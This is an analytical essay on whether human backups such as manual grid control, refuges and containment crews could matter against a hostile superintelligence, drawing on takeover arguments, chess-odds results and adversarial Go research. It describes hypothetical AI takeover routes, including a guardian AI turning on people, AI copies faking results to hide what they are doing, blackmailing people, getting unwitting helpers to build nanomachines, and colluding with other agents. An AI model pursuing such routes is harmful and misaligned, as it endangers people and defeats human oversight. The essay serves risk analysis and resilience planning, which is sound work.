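# Would Human Backups Be Useless Against a Hostile Superintelligence?

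## What the argument claims

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI that humanity relies on for protection against large-scale dangers such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, or other AIs. Engineers ask what to keep in reserve in case a protective system fails, and the same question applies here. One option is a human backup, which consists of the skills, manual controls, supplies and organisations that people keep ready for use without the guardian.

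According to a short argument, this backup would be wasted effort in the worst case, in which the guardian turns hostile or something hostile beats it. Humans would then face a superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task that matters in a conflict. The capability gap (the difference in ability between the hostile AI and the humans who oppose it) would be so wide that the AI would foresee and counter whatever people had held back. The argument does not cover failures without hostility, such as a guardian that breaks down, where a reserve has its ordinary uses.

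### Two hostile failures

A hostile failure can happen in two ways. The guardian can turn against humans, or a hostile rival AI can defeat or bypass the guardian. The attacker's starting position is very different in each case, though the two are easy to confuse.

A guardian that turns already runs things. Its entrenchment, which is how deeply people have built an AI into the infrastructure they live on, was the whole point of having it. It may schedule the power stations, filter the ministries' mail and hold the only current map of the water network. It has also had time, possibly years, to study the backup, suggest "improvements" to it and watch the people who could run it retire. If the guardian wrote the emergency manual, the manual isn't much of a backup. (There is one consolation. People built the guardian's data centres, so somebody probably knows where they are.)

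A rival AI may start with little, perhaps some stolen computing time and no official access. It has to beat the guardian or slip past it, and a fight may leave the rival damaged. A losing guardian may also warn people. But nobody may know where the rival's machines are, and if it has beaten humanity's best defender, the remaining humans are unlikely to be much of a threat to it.

### What a backup contains

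Much of a human backup would be mundane. The first priority is probably grid operators who can restart a regional network by hand, using wall diagrams and telephones, because so much else runs on electricity. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, about 2017) warned that a cyberattack on the US grid could do physical damage that would take months, arguably years, to repair. The operators need procedures on paper. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example that a plan for a power outage should not be stored on a computer.

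Human backups would also include food, medicine, shelter and a chain of command that survives the loss of the network. Some of this already exists, as Beckstead (2015) describes in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* Swiss communal bunkers have room, by one account, for the country's entire population, and hold four and a half months of food. At least nine countries have bunkers meant to keep a government working, which they built mainly with nuclear war in mind. American nuclear submarines carry crews of over a hundred and can stay under water for more than 90 days.

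Manual controls let people live without the AI, and they can also help contain it. An AI's survival dependencies are the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to keep running. Containment means cutting those dependencies so that a hostile AI can't act or spread. A crew that can open a breaker by hand can help do this.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out, the argument has four premises.

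1. **GAP.** The AI exceeds humans in every relevant skill.
2. **CONVERSION.** The gap becomes physical power before humans can respond.
3. **INDEPENDENCE.** The AI needs nothing that humans could withhold.
4. **WHOLENESS.** The attacker is whole: a hostile superintelligence that is unified, undamaged, established and unopposed by other AIs.

*Conclusion:* no preserved human skill changes the outcome.

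GAP is the premise its proponents state most plainly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, writes in its *Summary* (2026) that AI companies are "soon likely to develop systems that exceed the best humans at any task". This could mean exceeding the best individual at each task, which is a lower bar than exceeding humanity working together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's co-founder and its president, set the higher bar in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they describe a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively". Peterson and colleagues would insist on the higher bar, since they already count civilisation as a whole, including its people, institutions and machines, as a superintelligence. An AI might clear the lower bar well before the higher one, which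 is the relevant comparison for an organised backup because its members would work together.

CONVERSION is a claim about time as well as power. An AI that could build decisive weapons in ten years, but whose hostility is discovered in the first month, does not satisfy it. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and doubts that even a superintelligence could develop new weapons as fast as the authors suppose.

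INDEPENDENCE requires AI systems to be self-sufficient, with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Until then, they need people to do work such as mending power lines and making spare parts, and those people can refuse.

WHOLENESS is the easiest premise to overlook because it seems to follow from the word "superintelligence", though it doesn't. A hostile AI might be weaker than a superintelligence, not yet established, divided, opposed or damaged, and any one of these would make it a partial attacker. Kraus suggests that billions of competent AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might resist its takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude with one another instead.

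*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the broader case for worrying about misaligned AI into six premises and evaluated that version. Separating the premises here also helps locate disagreements that a single sentence would hide. For example, two sceptics of the book's thesis dispute largely different claims. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of the book, the book's first explicit premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The reviewer grants this and accepts that plans to contain or stop an entity so far ahead "will not work", but bets that nobody will build one. Kraus grants the superintelligence for the sake of discussion but doubts that it would win.

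The four premises also have to be true at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a story. In Kraus's summary, an AI steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic self-replicating factories. Until then, it lacks the factories that would free it from human industry. They don't offer the story as a forecast, so its details matter little, but even a story written to show humanity losing includes a period when the four premises are not all true.

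Someone who gives GAP a probability of 80 per cent, and each of the other three premises 80 per cent given the ones before it, should give all four together about 41 per cent. The other 59 per cent is the chance that this argument doesn't rule out a working backup, though a backup could still fail for other reasons.

### Three senses of "useless"

What would it mean for a backup to be useless? At least three things, of very different strength:

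- It *cannot win*: people who have it still cannot defeat the AI or take back control.
- It *cannot survive*: nobody lives through the attack because of it.
- It *cannot alter the outcome at all*: the same people die at the same time, and the AI ends up with the same things, whether or not anyone kept a backup.

To get from the four premises to "don't bother", the argument has to establish that the backup cannot alter the outcome at all. Showing that the backup would not win, or would not survive in the end, is not enough. A fallout shelter cannot win a nuclear war, but few people would call it useless for that reason. A town that keeps its water running for six weeks before it falls gives another country, or another AI, six weeks in which it might act.

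That is a universal claim. Let *s* stand for any hostile failure and *o* for any outcome. The claim is then that

P(*o* | *s*, backup) = P(*o* | *s*, no backup)

for every *s* and every *o*. A single realistic case in which the two sides differ is enough to refute it.

For example, a rival AI might get past the guardian and shut down one country's electricity grid, while running on rented servers in two data centres and controlling no robots. Crews who had practised could restart the grid by hand in three days, where untrained crews would need three weeks. The faster restart would save patients on ventilators who would otherwise have died, and give engineers working telephones to use in finding the two data centres. The AI might still win a year later, but the crews would have changed the outcome without needing a lucky human genius or a stupid machine.

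A defender of the argument can fairly reply that they meant a whole attacker, not this one. But the conclusion then narrows to "no preserved human skill changes the outcome *against a whole attacker*". That may well be true, but it isn't a reason to give up the backup unless nearly all hostile failures involve a whole attacker, and people deciding what to keep in reserve can't know in advance which kind they will face. The counterexample, for its part, shows only that a backup has some value, which may still be less than its cost.

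### Early statements of the claim

The argument is older than the current debate. Gizmodo retells a New York Times account of a conversation from about 2012 between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Musk described his planned Mars colony as an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that it would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too.

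The academic literature on refuges makes a similar exception for AI. Beckstead uses "refuge" to mean a place designed to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery. Building one pays off only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that outsiders could not. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many kinds of disaster. Beckstead is more doubtful in general, and he lists "runaway AI" with alien invasion under "overkill", where the survival condition fails. He writes that refuges would be "of limited use" there because such forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

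That is nearly all he writes on the point. It is a verdict about surviving, with a "probably" in it, and it concerns places to hide; manual controls and containment don't come up. It also speaks to what the AI *could* do to survivors. Whether it would take the trouble is another matter, and Beckstead himself mentions more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples whom most catastrophes would struggle to reach. (Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to this, as The Argument reports: an AI might kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by using up the oxygen or giving off too much waste heat.)

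The philosopher Toby Ord explains the exception statistically in *The Precipice*, in a passage that *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes. Spreading people over many places protects them only against risks that strike each place separately. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. If the risks were perfectly correlated, it would be 10 per cent. Ord thinks the risk from unaligned AI is close to perfectly correlated, and *Space settlement* suggests this is because a misaligned AI could travel between settlements as information, at the speed of light. This is a good argument against relying on distance, but a weaker one against a backup made up of people who know how to disconnect equipment.

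Peterson and colleagues come closest to the claim about *skills*, but their claim is about market value. They write that once machines exceed humans at all intellectual tasks, human skills will have "little or no economic value". They are discussing how people will earn a living when machines do everything better, and they propose giving everyone a share of the unclaimed resources of space. A skill loses its market value because a machine provides the same service for less. In a hostile failure, the machine no longer provides that service, so the price comparison doesn't apply. The same paper also contains an argument against the reach of GAP. To the degree that a computer system is formally secure, meaning that a mathematical proof rules out certain attacks, its security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. The authors concede that the proof assumes trustworthy hardware and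 that they can't exclude an AI talking its human handlers into letting it out.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls all other efforts at resilience meaningless "if humanity goes extinct" in the rest of its title. This is narrower than the full claim, though it sounds similar, because it applies only if extinction happens. Resilience can't help an extinct species, but the dispute is over whether some kinds of resilience make extinction less likely.

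Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as a product, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. The uselessness argument assumes that *g* and *e* are both 1 for a hostile superintelligence and cannot be lowered, so only prevention is worth funding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept similar reasoning about large asteroids. A large asteroid that causes a catastrophe at all will almost certainly cause a global one, so they advise against spending money on trying to lower *g*.

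They don't extend that advice to AI. They class an AI that kills humans to stop them interfering as an agency risk, in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody, and they concede that such an actor can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. However, they tentatively suggest that measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down may add resilience against such an AI, and give permanently staffed underground refuges as a possible example. They don't quantify the benefit, but because the three factors multiply, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.95 would cut the risk of extinction from such an AI by 5%.

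## Why a large intelligence gap is said to decide the outcome

The first premise, GAP, describes only the attacker's ability. It counts against a human backup only if a large enough gap makes defeat certain, whatever people hold in reserve. Defenders of the argument usually support that step by comparing the conflict to a game of chess.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell two such players apart, so for either man he would guess whichever next move looked best to him. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he still expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. The larger he thinks the skill gap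 is, the more probability he puts on those positions.

His other example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict that she will reach the airport even though she can't predict any of the turns. To do so, she needs to know that the driver wants to get her there, knows the city and plans well enough to manage it.

In the same way, people could be right to expect a superintelligence to beat them even if they have no idea how. Failing to imagine the attack is therefore almost no evidence of safety. Suppose an emergency planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a winning attack exists. If one does, she has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, because the AI plans so much better than she does. If she searches and finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 49 per cent. This is a problem for anyone designing a human backup, since people mostly prepare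 for the attacks they can think of.

Her failure isn't evidence of danger either. As the airport example shows, the 50 per cent came from the driver's aims, the driver's skill and how well that skill fits the city. That fit is easy to take for granted, but even the best driver won't reach the airport if the only bridge to it is down.

### Chimpanzees and slow aliens

The chess comparison understates the problem in one respect, because even a weak player knows the rules. Chimpanzees might foresee an attack by a larger animal, but they don't know the rules of their contest with humans and could not foresee a logging concession. Although chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, people decide which forests they keep.

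Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare humans facing a superintelligence to orangutans facing humans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people bear orangutans no ill will, but humans destroy their habitat anyway because they want the land. They add that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence would take that position from humans.

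Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the claim that humans dominate because of their individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge that generations of people worked out and passed on, and from institutions that let strangers coordinate. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to produce better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

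If she is right, the chimpanzee analogy supports GAP only at its higher threshold, where the AI exceeds humanity working together. But she also expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating with one another. Her objection may therefore make dominance harder to achieve but still possible.

Yudkowsky's best-known treatment of speed is a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers encode still pictures of another universe. Each picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one starts ten years later. Humanity works out the physics in the pictures and concludes that it is living in a simulation run by aliens who are slow and not very bright. Millennia later, the aliens are still trying to teach humans the word "rock". The humans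 hide their intelligence, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and solve the aliens' version of protein folding. Then they pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that came in the post, and the mixture assembles itself into tiny machines under human control. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

That makes the humans about 60 billion times faster. A much smaller advantage would still be worrying. If an AI thought 10,000 times faster than people, and a crew needed three days to restart a power grid by hand, the AI would have the equivalent of about 82 years to plan its next step.

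Yudkowsky also argues in the story that each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that human science comes nowhere near that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though he allows that it might still favor Newton's theory.

The story is weak as an argument for certain defeat because its author decides what the aliens notice. The aliens never suspect anything, their laboratories fill the order, and the vials work. The humans are also limited to the aliens' pace until the tiny machines exist. Thinking fast gives them a great deal of time to prepare, but they spend much of it waiting for the aliens to do physical work.

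### Yudkowsky's claim in full

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments that Yudkowsky published in 2022, claims that human ability is not an upper limit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work. It cites AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After about a day, AlphaZero had surpassed all human knowledge of the game without studying any human games. Yudkowsky argues that a system with enough cognitive power and a reasonable channel to the outside world could easily reach overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure".

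In Yudkowsky's example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who has no idea an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds better machinery, which builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and copy themselves using common elements in the air. The bacteria spread around the world, get into people's blood and attack at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, and writes that losing to such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

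A human backup would be completely useless against an attack like that, because knowing how to restart a power station would not keep anyone alive an hour longer. Most other accounts of human defeat leave some time between the first attack and the last. Any argument that a backup cannot alter the outcome at all therefore relies heavily on this scenario, which depends on whether such machines are physically possible and how soon an AI could build them.

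The chapter "We'd Lose" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the general argument that humans would lose to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a "hard call" to predict which strategy or strange technology a superintelligence would use, but an "easy call" to predict who would win, just as anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human. AI Frontiers reports that they extend this to an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human", because it could think faster, work around the clock and copy itself almost instantly, while a human adult takes about 20 years to produce.

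They also accept that a new superintelligence might need people at first. It could pay them, or blackmail them with stolen secrets. They point to a language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, which asked its followers for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. An AI might then break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually control machinery and robots directly. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists the questions that the chapter answers, including how long a superintelligence would need to gain a decisive technological lead.

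The two strongest statements of the claim both allow for a stage at which the AI needs people to do physical work. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, grants that a team of AGIs would outclass human researchers, but objects that they would still depend on people for laboratory work until they had built their own tools. Yudkowsky's example already includes an answer to this, since the person with the beaker doesn't know who the customer is. That would make refusal unlikely but not impossible, because someone at the protein firm might, for instance, check the order. Defeat would therefore become certain only once the AI no longer needed human help.

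### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people, as long as there were enough of them and they worked together.

Karnofsky starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. If training takes *C* operations and running one copy takes *r* operations per second, the computing used for training could run one copy for *C*/*r* seconds. He assumes *C* = 10³⁰ and *r* = 10¹⁴, which gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. The same computing could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That number is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.

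The result rests on several assumptions:

- One copy does the work of one person working remotely, at a person's pace.
- Training takes 10³⁰ operations. Karnofsky adapts this figure from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a human-level AI that arrives around 2036.
- Running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of the report's central estimate.
- The developer can still use the training hardware afterwards, or can afford as much again, and the hardware is as efficient at running models as at training them.
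- The copies share an aim and coordinate.

Nobody knows how much computation training a human-level AI will take, but a figure based on existing models would be far smaller. Public estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at a few times 10²⁶ operations. A language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second therefore uses about 10¹³ operations per second. If a model of that size matched a human remote worker, the calculation would change as follows.

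| Assumptions | Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Training run of 2025, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| Training run of 2025, cheaper running | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |

If a copy needed ten parallel streams of reasoning to match one person, the last row would fall to 160,000. If the training run had lasted only 100 days, the same machines could run 3.65 times as many copies at once as the table shows. Either way, an early arrival means a smaller starting population, closer in size to a large army than to a twentieth of the world's workers.

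Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, and he thinks they could soon number in the billions. But getting from 1.6 million to 317 million takes nearly eight doublings. People would have nearly eight months to respond if each doubling takes a month, and nearly eight years if each takes a year.

Even with his original numbers, Karnofsky's argument doesn't show that backups are useless. His AIs have human-level ability, so people can surprise them. He accepts that if their hostility became obvious too soon, humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would first need somewhere safe to run, perhaps a building that human allies rent for them, or a company's own servers, where they would fake results to hide what they were doing. He thinks they would probably manage it. That is a good reason to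 fear losing, but because the AIs would depend on servers that people could shut down until then, it matters whether anyone still knows how to cut the power to a data centre.

### What the chess comparison leaves out

Chess ratings turn the inference into a formula. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

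Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 91 per cent, and a gap of 800 points raises it to 99 per cent. The rating gap is the formula's only input. The formula doesn't need to include the number of pieces because both sides always start with sixteen.

Skill may not be enough if one side starts with much less. Stockfish can never beat a beginner if it has only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Handicap games show how much smaller disadvantages in material matter. In a hostile failure, an entrenched guardian already has most of the resources, while a rival running on stolen computing time might have very few. Grace says she knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence always eventually outweighs advantages in money, allies, legal rights and trust.

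There also has to be room to play better. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a careful child can draw with any opponent. Grace calls this room "headroom" and guesses that the contests that matter have plenty of it, particularly those where success depends on being better than an opponent. But she thinks some tasks have little, because humans already do them nearly as well as possible or because, as with long-range weather forecasts, more thinking soon stops helping. War as a whole looks much more like chess than tic-tac-toe, but some of the jobs in a human backup look closer to tic-tac-toe. Once a crew has opened a breaker and padlocked it, even a brilliant opponent cannot close it over a data cable. The opponent can still try to trick the crew or send something to cut the lock, so the benefit is that it needs people or machines it may not have.

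Finally, the gap matters only if the weaker side takes part in the contest. A control room with no network connection takes no part in a hacking contest, and a crew that accepts orders only in person, from people it knows, avoids most contests of persuasion. People can't opt out of a pandemic this way, and they can't easily opt out once a guardian runs their water supply. In Yudkowsky's two stories, the victims can't opt out at all, because they don't know there is a contest until they have lost it.

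### Is intelligence power?

Adam Elkus makes a broader objection in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He argues that intelligence is only potential power, and that whoever has it must turn it into actual power despite obstacles in the world. He calls these obstacles "friction", a term he borrows from Carl von Clausewitz, and complains that only the humans face it in stories of AI takeover.

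Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Many people had thought Putin clever, and he had a state's secret services. But he planned almost alone and depended on informants, spies and officers who each reported what he wanted to hear. Elkus also cites the American public health system, which had enormous expertise but couldn't get the public to wear masks, and the Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. An AI that had to work through people would also meet people who lie, cheat and refuse, and much of its data would be fake. He concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

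One reply is that a public health campaign fails if half the population ignores it, whereas the AI in *AGI Ruin* needs only one person to do its lab work. If each person it approaches has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, approaching 500 people gives it about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one helper.

That calculation assumes that a failed approach has no consequences for the attacker. If each approach also had a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attempt, the chance of finding a helper before the first alarm would be 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. A more skilful attacker, with a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm per approach, would find a helper first 99 per cent of the time. So friction protects people only to the extent that somebody notices a failed attempt and can act on it, which depends partly on how well they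 have prepared.

Yudkowsky's deeper reply depends on how he defines intelligence. He complains in *AGI Ruin* that most people hear the word as a kind of status that comes with going to college, whereas he means "actually useful cognitive power". On that definition, knowing which informants are lying is part of intelligence, so a planner who believes flattering reports has less of it than people supposed. Elkus's examples then show what happens to planners who aren't intelligent enough.

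This answers Elkus. If intelligence means whatever ability gets results against resistance, the side with far more of it wins almost by definition. But it is then no longer obvious that an AI company would be building that kind of ability. Beating every expert at mathematics, programming and biology is good evidence of a narrower kind of intelligence, but weaker evidence that a system can run a conspiracy through people it has never met.

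Grace gives rough evidence that the narrower kind of intelligence often fails to turn into control. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, isn't a major force in the world. The standard answer is that all humans are nearly identical in ability, so comparisons between them are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Grace disputes this for chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and amateurs may be only 400 to 2,800 points above random play.

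Her evidence still concerns gaps far smaller than the one in the argument. She thinks the result would depend on how much total thinking the AIs could do and how much of it went into taking power. They probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations.

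## What contests between unequal opponents show

The Elo formula assumes that both chess players start with the same pieces. If the stronger player starts with fewer, we can treat the missing material as a deduction of *H* points from the rating gap *D*:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*D* − *H*)/400)).

A partial handicap helps less than people might expect. With a rating gap of 1,200 points and no handicap, the weaker player's expected score is 0.001. A handicap worth 800 points closes two-thirds of the gap but raises that score to only about 0.09.

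The people running a human backup would be in a similar position. They would be less skilled than a hostile AI, but they might control more of the power stations, factories and soldiers, or know of a weakness in the AI. Contests in which the less skilled side had one of these advantages give some idea of how much each one helps.

### Chess with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program developed by volunteers. In the past few years, some of them have trained versions of it to play humans at odds, meaning the program starts without one of its pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers.

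An extra knight used to be enough for grandmasters to outscore a strong chess program. In three matches against grandmasters at knight odds, Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a version of Leela specially trained to play without a knight won 14 of 18 games and lost two in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. The knight was as big an advantage as before, but the program was much better at playing without it. Similarly, human backups that could hold off one generation of hostile AI may not be enough against the next.

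Humans do even worse in faster games. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best speed chess players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. He drew a match of very short games at queen odds. Kaufman also reports, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, that Alexei Sarana, another top player, lost 12.5–0.5 at knight odds. Levy Rozman, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), won 3–2 at queen odds.

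In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games when it gave up its queen in return for one of the human's knights. Most serious attempts were at three minutes a side plus one second a move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won 20–14. The runner-up lost 32–25.

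These games lasted only a few minutes each. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that they prove nothing because people blunder too easily at that speed. Kaufman replied that the programs would perform several hundred rating points worse in long games.

He had some evidence for this from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The humans had an average rating of 2,166 and 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Under the Elo formula, that 71 per cent score implies a lead of 155 points over the humans and a rating of about 2,321. In blitz games at the same handicap against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, which implies a rating of about 2,909.

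Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so most of that difference of nearly 600 points probably comes from the humans' extra time to think. The two groups of players also differed, and many of those in Jerusalem were juniors who were probably stronger than their ratings. Leela Chess Zero's estimates put the rating a player needs to break even in long games at about 2,600 at knight odds and about 2,400 at rook odds. The extra time was therefore worth more to the humans than starting a rook ahead instead of a knight. In a hostile failure, the closest equivalent is anything that slows the conflict down, although a hostile AI could also use the extra time, which Leela didn't.

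By the same estimates, a human rated about 2,000 could probably break even against a program missing two knights. At queen odds in blitz, the human needs to be close to an International Master, or about 2,400. Subtracting 600 points for a long game leaves about 1,800, the level of a good club player. This rough extrapolation implies that someone who would lose every normal game to a grandmaster could break even in a long game against a superhuman program that started without its queen.

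Players who started a rook ahead still had to play very accurately to win. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela made positions as complicated as possible, and its chances depended on human mistakes. The humans who won mostly did so by exchanging pieces until little remained except their extra material. This is a reason to prefer backup procedures with few steps and decisions.

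In chess, a player can't get more pieces from outside the game. Leela stays a rook down until it wins something on the board, whereas an AI that began with stolen computing time could earn money and rent more. Chess players also know that a game has started and can see every piece, which might not be true of people facing a hostile AI. But chess players aren't allowed to switch off the computer, even though doing so would help them. One of the Jerusalem games, at two-knight odds, was drawn because the computer crashed in a position that its opponent would probably have lost.

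Preparation can also make up for a lack of skill. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player describes using a 250-year-old opening line against the knight-odds version of Leela. This is one person's account of one opponent, but researchers have studied the same idea much more thoroughly in Go.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A weaker player can receive handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. Go players commonly guess that a top professional needs two or three of them for an even game against the best programs, though this rests on much less evidence than Leela's results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) states that a professional who received nine would win virtually every game against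 any opponent, human or machine.

Wang and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, without playing Go well. They trained a second program solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could use the copy's neural network to predict its replies. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacking program.

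The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the threat just one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which was already enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, or the equivalent of one graphics processor running for six years.

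Human amateurs can beat this attacker. The Elo system can't represent that, because it gives each player a single number. If the attacker's general play put it 2,000 points below KataGo, the formula would predict that it scores one point against KataGo in every 100,000 games.

If a rival AI beats the guardian, humanity's best defender, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the rival's abilities are broad and far beyond those of humans. KataGo lost to a program that loses to amateurs, so a rival might get past the guardian with a trick that wouldn't work on people.

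People can also use the weakness themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. He also won every game in which he gave that program a handicap of three, five or nine stones, so knowing the weakness more than made up for even the largest handicap.

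But a computer search had to find the weakness first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. People preparing a backup would need to run a similar search before the failure, on a copy of the AI that stayed the same while they lost to it thousands of times. They might be able to do this with a guardian, since they own it, but not with a rival that nobody has seen.

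They would also need the weakness to last. KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind much of the work, gives further results in *Beyond the Board*.

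| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version, searching further | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences removed the weakness. The attackers mostly found new versions of the ring, which has a huge number of variations, as KataGo's developer pointed out in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. One attacker found a new kind of position, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

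The defences made the attacks harder, especially for people. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand in March 2024, but the program was playing with almost no search in the game shown on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. According to the website, the technique is difficult for humans to learn and requires more precision as the program searches further. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to later versions.

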